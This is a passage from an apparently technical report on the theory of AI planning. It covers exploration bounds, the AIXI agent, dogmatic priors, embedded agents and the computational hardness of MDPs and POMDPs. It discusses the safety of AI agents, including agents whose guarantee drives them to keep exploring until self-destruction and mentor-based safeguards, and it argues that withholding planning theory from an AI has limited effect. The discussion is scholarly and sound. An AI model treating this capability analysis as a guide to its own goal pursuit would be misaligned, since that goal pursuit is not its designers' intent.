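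Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by about S, the number of states. An agent with a known reward must estimate how much future reward follows each action. If the goal could be anything, the agent needs the probabilities of all the possible next states, because a later goal may depend on any of them. With 20 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and ε at 0.2, the formulas give 8 million attempts for a known goal and 160 million for an unknown one, before constants and logarithms. The lock needed only 21 because its transitions involve no chance. Ridel and Cohen showed that the extra factor disappears from the leading term if the goal comes from a fairly small set known in advance.

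Reward-free exploration is the closest the theory comes to a general capability for pursuing goals. It lets an agent learn the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues' theorem requires. But the result is a table of probabilities for one environment, and the agent has to learn a new table for the next.

Adding agents can't always make up for having fewer rounds of exploration. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) studies many agents that explore in parallel and pool their findings between rounds. If there are as many rounds as steps in an attempt, a moderate number of agents is enough. With fewer rounds, the number of agents needed can grow exponentially. On the lock, one agent can finish in 21 rounds, but a single round of blind guesses would take about a million agents for a good chance of success.

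Practical systems often replace these procedures with a curiosity reward, which can go wrong. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses rewards for surprising observations in an environment with a random display. Even after the agent knows the display's exact probabilities, each new symbol is still surprising, so the agent keeps earning reward by watching the display and learns nothing. Rewarding information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty, avoids this particular problem.

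### When the agent cannot tell where it is

These guarantees depend on the number of states and require the agent to recognise a state when it returns to it. If the agent can't recognise states, the lock becomes hard again. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a version in which the agent sees the same blank signal at every step until the end, so it learns from a failure only that something in the sequence was wrong. With A actions and m steps, learning takes on the order of A^(m−1) attempts, which is about half a million for two actions and 20 steps.

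Too much detail in an agent's observations can hinder it as much as too little. A robot's camera, for example, may never produce the same image twice, even in the same room. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs combination-lock problems in which every observation is likely to be new, so the agent can't work out which state it is in or when it went wrong. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) shows that letting the agent restart from states along the way doesn't solve this problem in general.

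The remedy is to assume some structure. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) proves that learning can take exponentially many attempts without such assumptions. It also gives an algorithm that uses them, and the number of attempts this algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of distinct observations. Another kind of structure is an environment whose behavior is determined by a short list of numerical features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports a method for such environments in which the number of attempts depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

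The locks are worst cases, and most real tasks give some hint of progress. A chemist often sees a colour change long before obtaining the final product. Still, exploring efficiently requires knowing or learning which situations are alike, and that depends on the domain.

### Trying everything, including what destroys the agent

A wrong action in the lock only sends the agent back to the start. Much of the theory similarly assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This assumption is called ergodicity. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it.

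An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it then stands. This is a very strong guarantee, but an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

Suppose such an agent has pressed a red button nine times, with poor results, and never presses it again. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth press. If the agent were in that environment, it would miss this reward and break its guarantee. It can't rule that environment out without pressing the button again, so it must. The same argument applies to every later press and to any computable sequence of actions, so the agent must try each such sequence infinitely often.

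If one of those things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can act freely in the real world would normally have that ability. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

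An agent that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs, as the idealised agent AIXI does, may decide that another experiment isn't worthwhile, so the theorem doesn't show that every capable agent will destroy itself. In one example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if that time ever comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, another try has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a large reward, but maximising expected reward doesn't require finding every one. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it.

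Other researchers had already proposed safeguards, including penalties for risk, practice in simulation, and taking only actions the agent can probably reverse. Cohen and his colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

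Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee can still fall into a trap while acting on its current beliefs.

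Later work specifies when an agent can ask for help less and less often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm either keeps consulting its mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the rate of questions and the regret can approach zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this second result to MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, provided the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states.

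Other methods use caution or an existing policy. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a cautious bandit algorithm that can decline to act when a mistake might be irreparable. Without a mentor, its average regret per step falls to zero if the situations it meets come from a fixed distribution. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from existing policies. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent respects a safety constraint throughout learning and its average regret still falls to zero. Both methods give up the goal of succeeding in every possible environment, and their safety depends on something the designer supplies, either a harmless way to abstain or a policy that already works.

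## AIXI, a planner for every computable environment

Each exploration method described so far works for some class of environments, such as those with few states. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that assumes only that a computer program could generate the environment's responses. AIXI is the limiting case of general planning knowledge, with one formula that applies unchanged to chess, factories and chemistry laboratories.

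### The formula

In each period the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI's action in period k as

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

Here m is the last period of the agent's life. Each max runs over the possible actions, and each Σ(e) over the possible percepts. The final sum covers every program q that returns the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ, and ℓ(q) is q's length in bits.

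The formula is easiest to read from the right, where each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment, including its rewards. A program's weight halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about 1/1,000,000. The simpler environment therefore starts out about 1,000 times more likely.

Learning happens through the condition on q. A program that gets any past percept wrong drops out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The square bracket adds up future rewards. The alternating max and Σ are the Bellman equation written out period by period, with the remaining programs in place of known transition probabilities. The state is the entire history, so the environment need not be Markov. The prior is the new part, and Hutter says the planning half is ordinary decision theory.

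Suppose that only two programs survive, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter is eight times likelier, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under both, action A pays 0.6 per period. Action B always pays 0 under the short program and always pays 1 under the long one. One try of B settles which is right. With m periods left, trying B first is worth

(1/9) × m + (8/9) × 0.6 × (m − 1)

and always choosing A is worth 0.6m. The two are equal at m = 12, so AIXI tries B if it has more than 12 periods left. As in a POMDP, exploring needs no separate bonus.

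### Learning by watching and learning by acting

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. His prior for a string is the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when its input is random coin flips. Coin flips produce any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so strings with short programs are the most likely.

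This prior predicts computable sequences very well. Its error on each symbol is 1 minus the probability it assigned to that symbol, and the squared errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35, however long the sequence runs.

No comparable guarantee holds for an agent whose actions affect what happens. Hutter gives the example of an environment where one action out of N earns a reward and the rest earn nothing. If the right action is an arbitrary 20-bit code, any agent may need about a million tries. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the length of the code, as it did for the combination lock with blank signals.

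In another of Hutter's examples, an agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven (reward 1) or hell (reward 0), and two possible environments differ only in which action leads where. Any first action leads to hell in one of them, so no agent, including AIXI, can do well in every computable environment.

### A score for intelligence

What AIXI does achieve is the highest possible average. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It turns this into a score for any policy π:

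Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program for μ.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it does very well in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation would score higher. Looking two steps ahead would raise the score further, since in some environments, like the factory machine, giving up some reward early leads to more later.

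AIXI has the maximum score. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), this means that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though others can do better in particular environments. AIXI's first place is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from AIXI's own equations, so it measures the same weighted average that AIXI maximises.

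No one can run this test exactly because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition that cannot be used directly to evaluate real agents.

### The cost of considering every program

AIXI is not computable. Its formula sums over programs, including some that run forever without producing the next percept, and no general procedure can identify all of these. The formula also ignores computation time. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted using the product of two large primes. AIXI would need very few observations to decrypt it because the decryption rule is short, but carrying out the rule means factoring the product, which takes an ordinary computer an impractically long time.

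To get something computable, Hutter designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per period. It works as follows:

1. Generate every string of a fixed length and check whether it is a proof that some program never overestimates its own future reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each period, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each proposes an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
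4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a program could get selected every time by always predicting an enormous reward. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. AIXItl excludes programs that lack such a proof, however well they act.

Each action takes about t × 2^l steps. For l = 50 and t = one million, that is about 10²¹ steps, which would take 19 minutes on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. A 50-bit program is only as long as about six characters of text. At 100 bits, one action would take about 40 billion years. The search for proofs takes additional time, and Hutter expects it to take much longer than running the programs, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program.

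Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, in 2011. It replaced AIXI's exhaustive alternation of max and Σ with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It also replaced the set of all programs with a family of predictors that use only a limited stretch of recent history, so it no longer covered every computable environment. It learned small games from experience, including noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a reduced version of *Pac-Man*. These games are far smaller than those MuZero later mastered.

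### A prior that rules out experiments

The length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it. This hardly matters for Solomonoff's predictor. Any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing computers adds only a fixed amount to the bound on errors.

AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), using what they call the dogmatic prior. The dogma can be any computable policy. They construct an environment that behaves as AIXI's original prior predicts while the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and multiplies the original prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

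In the factory machine example, suppose the dogma is "never repair" and ε is 0.1. As long as the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and the agent remains 91% sure that a repair would bring eternal punishment.

Rescaling the machine's rewards to Leike and Hutter's range of 0 to 1 turns −3 into 0 and 10 into 1. From the Worn state, never repairing then gives a discounted average reward of 0.54, and the best policy gives 0.62. The agent assigns probability 0.91 to a repair being worth nothing, and otherwise a repair can be worth at most 1, so its expected value is at most 0.09. An agent that has learned to expect 0.54 from obedience will therefore run the Worn machine for ever. It would consider a repair only if it expected 0.1 or less from obedience.

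The same construction works for almost any behaviour. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is the uniquely optimal one under some prior. An AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure, and some choices of the measure's weights give an agent that does nothing almost the maximum score. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the dogmatic prior to Bayesian agents that consider the same environments, even if their mixture of those environments is not itself one of them.

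An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because a threat about the distant future doesn't affect it. Bayesian agents also learn to act optimally if they know that their environment is an MDP in which every mistake is recoverable, and if they look further and further ahead over time.

Leike and Hutter call the computers behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Requiring short translators between computers doesn't help much, because the dogmatic computer in the example above needs only about four extra bits to run the original computer's programs, and if the dogma is simple, the translator in the other direction is short too. Forcing the agent to explore more would break the dogma, but it brings back the danger that the agent will try everything, including actions that destroy it.

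### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to alter the player. A real machine, however, can lose power, or its own actions can lead to changes in its program.

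The obvious fix is to have the agent use Solomonoff's prior to predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI, and they tested it on a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence grows. With AIXI's usual prior, that probability stays above a fixed positive level.

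The failure may never occur in practice, since the proof uses specially chosen actions that the agent might never take. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 also lets the agent learn any environment that has no randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling works in random environments, but the question is still open.

The probabilities sum to less than 1 because some programs stop producing percepts. In a second paper from the same year, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask whether to treat the missing probability as the agent's death or only as ignorance of what comes next. In one of their environments, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action has an even chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. With a discount factor of ½ that applies from the first period,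 always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if no reward follows an ending. But an agent that rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 values the risky policy at 2, so it takes the risk every time. The same paper extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of goals.

Another approach enlarges the set of hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. With it, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent.

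An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and this changes how it acts. Suppose two identical copies must each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard game theory recommends betrayal. The embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. This is progress on treating the agent as part of the world, but these agents still have unlimited computing power, which no physical system has.

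### How much is in the line

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein wrote with Hutter, Legg and others, uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence is lower on the scale, roughly at the level of a median person. Superintelligence is between the two, and would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, though they don't apply it literally, to argue that intelligence has no natural stopping point near the human level and that more computation could in principle keep bringing machines closer to AIXI.

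Genewein and colleagues also say that training a large model to predict huge amounts of text resembles a limited version of Solomonoff's prediction. AIXI's design would add explicit planning and search on top of the predictor. They take this as some support for the view that present methods can achieve a great deal, but they concede that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, since understanding thermodynamics does not immediately enable someone to build an engine.

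AIXI's one-line formula is a nearly complete definition of what it would mean to pursue any reward in any computable environment, though it leaves out the agent's own place in the world. It provides very little of the ability to do so. Its method of planning is the alternation of max and Σ, which Bellman had in the 1950s, and Leike and Hutter showed that with a suitable prior the same formula makes almost any behaviour optimal, including doing nothing. Useful behaviour depends on a prior that favours the environments the agent will actually meet, so this planner too relies on knowledge of its world.

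*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) rewrites AIXI for quantum mechanics and obtains a recognisable Bellman equation, but researchers have not agreed on a quantum prior to use in it.

AIXI weakens the case for leaving planning theory out of an AI. A scientific AI with good world models may lack only a planning method, and AIXI shows that the basic method is a short, widely published rule. Withholding that rule would remove the part of planning theory that is easiest to restore. Knowledge of how to apply the rule without examining every possible future is harder to restore. Value functions and tree search supply some of that knowledge, and how useful it is depends on how far any method can reduce the computation.

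## How much computation planning takes

AIXI's planning rule is short, but no computer can carry it out, and even its bounded version is far too slow to use. Faster methods exist, but results in computational complexity theory limit how fast any possible method can be. If those limits are strict enough, knowing the theory doesn't give an agent a general ability to reach goals, because the agent could never finish the calculations.

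### Four classes of problems

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work grows with n, the length of the problem's description. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n⁴.

NP contains the problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The best-known example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

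Each class contains the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class has a fast translation into it, called a reduction. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that P and EXP differ, so EXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though most experts believe it differs from both.

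### Short descriptions and long lists of states

Planning in a Markov decision process (MDP) takes polynomial time if the problem lists all its states. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, say it takes about K⁴ operations when there are at most K states, K actions and K steps, or about six million operations when K is 50. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the standard versions of the problem are P-complete, which suggests that using many processors wouldn't speed them up much.

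The difficulty is the length of the list of states. A description of fifty yes-or-no variables, like the fifty machines earlier, fits on a page, but the list of their joint states has about 10¹⁵ entries. A computer that updates 10¹⁸ states a second could finish one sweep of value iteration over them in about a millisecond, but with 100 variables the sweep would take about 40,000 years.

Researchers therefore study compactly described problems separately. In classical planning, the simplest kind, a state is a set of yes-or-no facts, each action has preconditions and effects, and nothing happens by chance. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. One reason is that even the shortest plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 50 discs needs 2⁵⁰ − 1 moves, which would take about 36 million years at one move a second.

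Adding chance makes planning EXP-complete when the MDP is described compactly and the agent may act for a very long time. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000) point out in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time.

### Why hidden states make planning hard

When the agent can't see the state, planning becomes hard even if the list of states is short. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use reductions from 3-SAT that make the reason fairly easy to see. A simplified version starts from a formula with n variables and m clauses and turns it into a POMDP:

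1. Chance picks one of the m clauses at random and doesn't reveal it.
2. The agent sets the variables one at a time, each to true or false.
3. At the end, the agent earns 1 if its settings satisfy the chosen clause and 0 if they don't.

A state records only the chosen clause, the current step and whether the clause holds yet, so there are about 2mn states. If the agent could see the clause, it would only need to make one part of it true. Since it can't, it can be sure of the reward only by choosing settings that satisfy every clause. If no such settings exist, any choice fails at least one clause, so the chance of success is at most 1 − 1/m. Anyone who can compute the best expected reward can therefore tell whether the formula has a solution.

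For example, given the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", every setting of x and y fails exactly one. The best chance of success is therefore 0.75 when the clause is hidden and 1 when it is visible.

This reduction shows that POMDPs are at least as hard as anything in NP. It extends to PSPACE if every second variable is set at random and the agent sees the result before setting the next one. The agent then needs a reply to every possible sequence of random settings, so its policy is a tree with exponentially many branches. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which makes them even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a polynomial-time algorithm. Planning for a cooperating team whose members see different signals is harder still, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

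Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with no time limit, whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. This matters less when the agent discounts future rewards, because it can still approximate the true value even though the exact yes-or-no question remains undecidable. In the factory, with γ at 0.9, everything after the first 100 periods is worth less than 0.003 in total, so the owner can ignore it and still get very close. Without discounting, there may be no point after which later rewards can safely be ignored, and Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that even approximate answers can be impossible to compute.

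### What better sensors do

In the reduction, the agent learns nothing about the chosen clause until the end. Golowich and colleagues asked how hard planning is if every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if any two beliefs about the state lead to predictions about the next observation that differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. This γ is not the discount factor. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = ½.

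With such a sensor, an agent that starts with the wrong belief will, on average, approach the right one exponentially fast as observations come in. The planner can therefore ignore everything except a window of recent actions and observations. The window's length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, which gives a quasipolynomial algorithm. Its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2ⁿ. However, the guarantee has no direct practical use, because the constants in the proof require a window of more than 10¹³ steps when γ is ½.

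Dobson and colleagues reached a similar running time under a weaker condition. They require only that the state can be guessed correctly from the current observation with at least some fixed probability ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is ½, ten guesses in a row will all be wrong only about one time in a thousand. A correct guess would make everything before it irrelevant, but the planner can't determine which guesses were correct, so it keeps a probability distribution over when the last correct guess happened and plans with that.

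For the factory's test part, ρ is 0.6. The owner should guess Worn after every spoiled part and after one sound part in three, which gives a 60% chance of being right in either state. Dobson and colleagues also show that a computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, but finding the best γ is NP-hard.

Both papers make their assumptions about the sensors because those are often easier to change than the system. Dobson and colleagues give the example of deciding when to feed a baby. Parents can't change how hunger develops, but they can measure how much milk the baby drinks. By the same reasoning, a chemical plant with good sensors should be easier to plan for than a negotiation, where the other side's intentions stay hidden.

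### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The results differ in how much they take for granted.

| Problem | Result | Unproved assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|
| MDP with listed states | Polynomial time | None needed |
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
| Finite-horizon POMDP | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
| Compactly described MDP, very long horizon | EXP-complete | None |
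| Infinite-horizon POMDP | Undecidable | None |
| γ-observable POMDP, approximate answer | Quasipolynomial time, with a matching lower bound | Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that needs fewer. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the exponent in OpenAI's running time grows like

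n log log n / √(log n)

instead of like n. This is only slightly slower growth, but it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that a Claude research model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The new algorithms don't make practical planning faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with almost 40,000 digits. Fortnow notes that the algorithm also doesn't improve on the known algorithms for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, where the best still take about 2ⁿ steps.

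But the refutation does affect the lower bound for observable POMDPs. Golowich and colleagues had shown that a planner much faster than theirs would solve 3-SAT in fewer steps than the hypothesis allowed. Since the hypothesis is false, their result no longer rules out such a planner. Dobson and colleagues still cited the bound in November 2026, correctly describing it as conditional on the hypothesis.

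The bound may still be nearly true, because the reduction behind it remains valid. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a planning problem whose size is roughly exponential in √n. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, far fewer than OpenAI's algorithm needs. If no algorithm for 3-SAT is much faster than OpenAI's, the old bound holds with only a slightly smaller exponent.

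Golowich and colleagues also assumed the hypothesis to prove a second result, for sensors that distinguish any two individual states but not all mixtures of them. In this case the reduction produces a planning problem of only polynomial size, so a planner whose running time was polynomial in the problem's size and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. No such planner exists if P and NP differ, which is a weaker form of the result that doesn't need the hypothesis.

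In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two main reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would solve all the others as well. Gasarch finds the second reason more convincing. The first looks weaker now, since long failure was also a reason to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the second still holds because the new algorithm doesn't carry over to the rest of NP. His co-blogger Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, that none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI had released earlier that October brought P versus NP closer to being settled. The assumption behind the PSPACE results is safer still, because if P equalled PSPACE it would equal NP too.

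### Does hardness rule out a general planner?

No algorithm can plan well in every environment in a reasonable time, even with a perfect world model, so knowing the theory can't provide that ability. But these hardness results are about the worst cases, and an agent can be very capable without handling those, so the results don't show that general goal pursuit is impossible.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on boards of any size is EXP-complete, so the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero still beat a world-champion program on the ordinary board. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel to Garey and Johnson* (2026) reports that deciding whether a player can reach a given level is NP-complete in *Super Mario Brothers* and many other Nintendo games, and that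 some versions are PSPACE-complete or undecidable. Children can still finish these games because the designers made levels that people can finish.

People make useful plans under the same limits, so computational hardness doesn't rule out useful planning. To outdo people, an AI system's plans would have to be better than theirs but wouldn't have to be optimal.

Problems often have structure that makes them much easier than their size suggests. If fifty machines wear out independently and each has its own repair crew, the owner can solve the two-state problem for one machine and use the answer for all of them. But if one crew looks after every machine, repairing one delays the others, so the problem no longer divides cleanly into one per machine.

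Random sampling can make the amount of computation independent of the number of states. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed this with sparse sampling, an algorithm that needs only a simulator. From the present state, it tries each action a few times in the simulator and repeats this from every resulting state, down to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. With k actions, C samples per action and depth H, this takes about (kC)^H calls to the simulator.

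The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With two actions and five samples of each, looking six steps ahead takes about a million calls. But with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than six steps away still have over half the total weight. To get their share below 1%, the agent has to look 44 steps ahead, which takes about 10⁴⁴ calls. Kearns and his co-authors proved that any method with access only to a simulator faces this kind of exponential growth in the worst case. AlphaZero avoids most of this computation by using learned values, but those values work for only one game.

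Approximation doesn't always help either. In the 3-SAT reduction with 100 clauses, the best expected reward is 1 if the formula has a solution and at most 0.99 if it doesn't, so a rough estimate isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. But if the agent has to succeed 500 times in a row, with a new hidden clause each time, the best expected reward is still 1 if there is a solution and below 0.007 if there isn't. An estimate that is off by as much as 0.4 is then enough to decide whether the formula has a solution. Golowich and colleagues cite earlier proofs that approximating the best reward of a POMDP to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard.

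An agent can't always avoid the difficulty by doing the computation in advance either, as MuZero does when it trains for years of game time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that some optimal policies have no description of polynomial length, unless PSPACE equals a class that experts believe is much smaller. Golowich and colleagues extended this to approximately optimal policies, under a similar assumption. An agent could settle for the best policy with a short description, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Policies that respond only to the latest observation are short, but they can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy.

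These results rule out a planner that is both fast and nearly optimal in every environment. Faster computers help little, since a thousandfold increase in speed lets value iteration handle only about ten more yes-or-no variables. Finding structure in the problem can help much more. For example, discovering that a problem with 100 such variables consists of two unrelated halves reduces about 10³⁰ states to two sets of 10¹⁵.

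Such a discovery usually depends on knowing the subject. An engineer knows which parts of a plant affect each other, and an AI trained on engineering would learn this too, whether or not it had studied planning theory. The theory adds methods for using that structure, by splitting a problem up, sampling it or learning values for it. An AI that knew the structure but not these methods could still waste enormous amounts of computation on problems that the structure makes manageable.

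## Differential games, or control against an opponent

Except in the board games, the agent has so far faced no opponent. A machine, for example, wears out at the same rate whatever its owner plans. In a chase, an opponent watches what the agent does and responds. Control theory handles this by adding a second controller who wants the opposite result. The problem is then a differential game, a control problem in continuous time with two or more controllers whose aims conflict. Solving it means finding a strategy that works even against the best possible reply.

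Rufus Isaacs worked out the theory in the early 1950s as a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. According to *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015), other researchers largely ignored it until Isaacs published a book in 1965.

### A minimum and a maximum

With a single controller, the basic tool is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the Bellman equation in continuous time. If V(x, t) is the lowest cost still to come from state x at time t, then

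∂V/∂t + min over u of { L + ∇V · f } = 0

The controller's action is u, the cost per second is L, and the velocity of the state is f, which depends on u. The gradient ∇V gives the change in V for a small move in each direction, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the state's movement changes V, the cost still to come. On the best course, the cost still to come falls at the rate L.

Now let an opponent choose an action v that also affects f and L, with the aim of making the total cost as high as possible. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

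∂V/∂t + min over u of max over v of { L + ∇V · f } = 0

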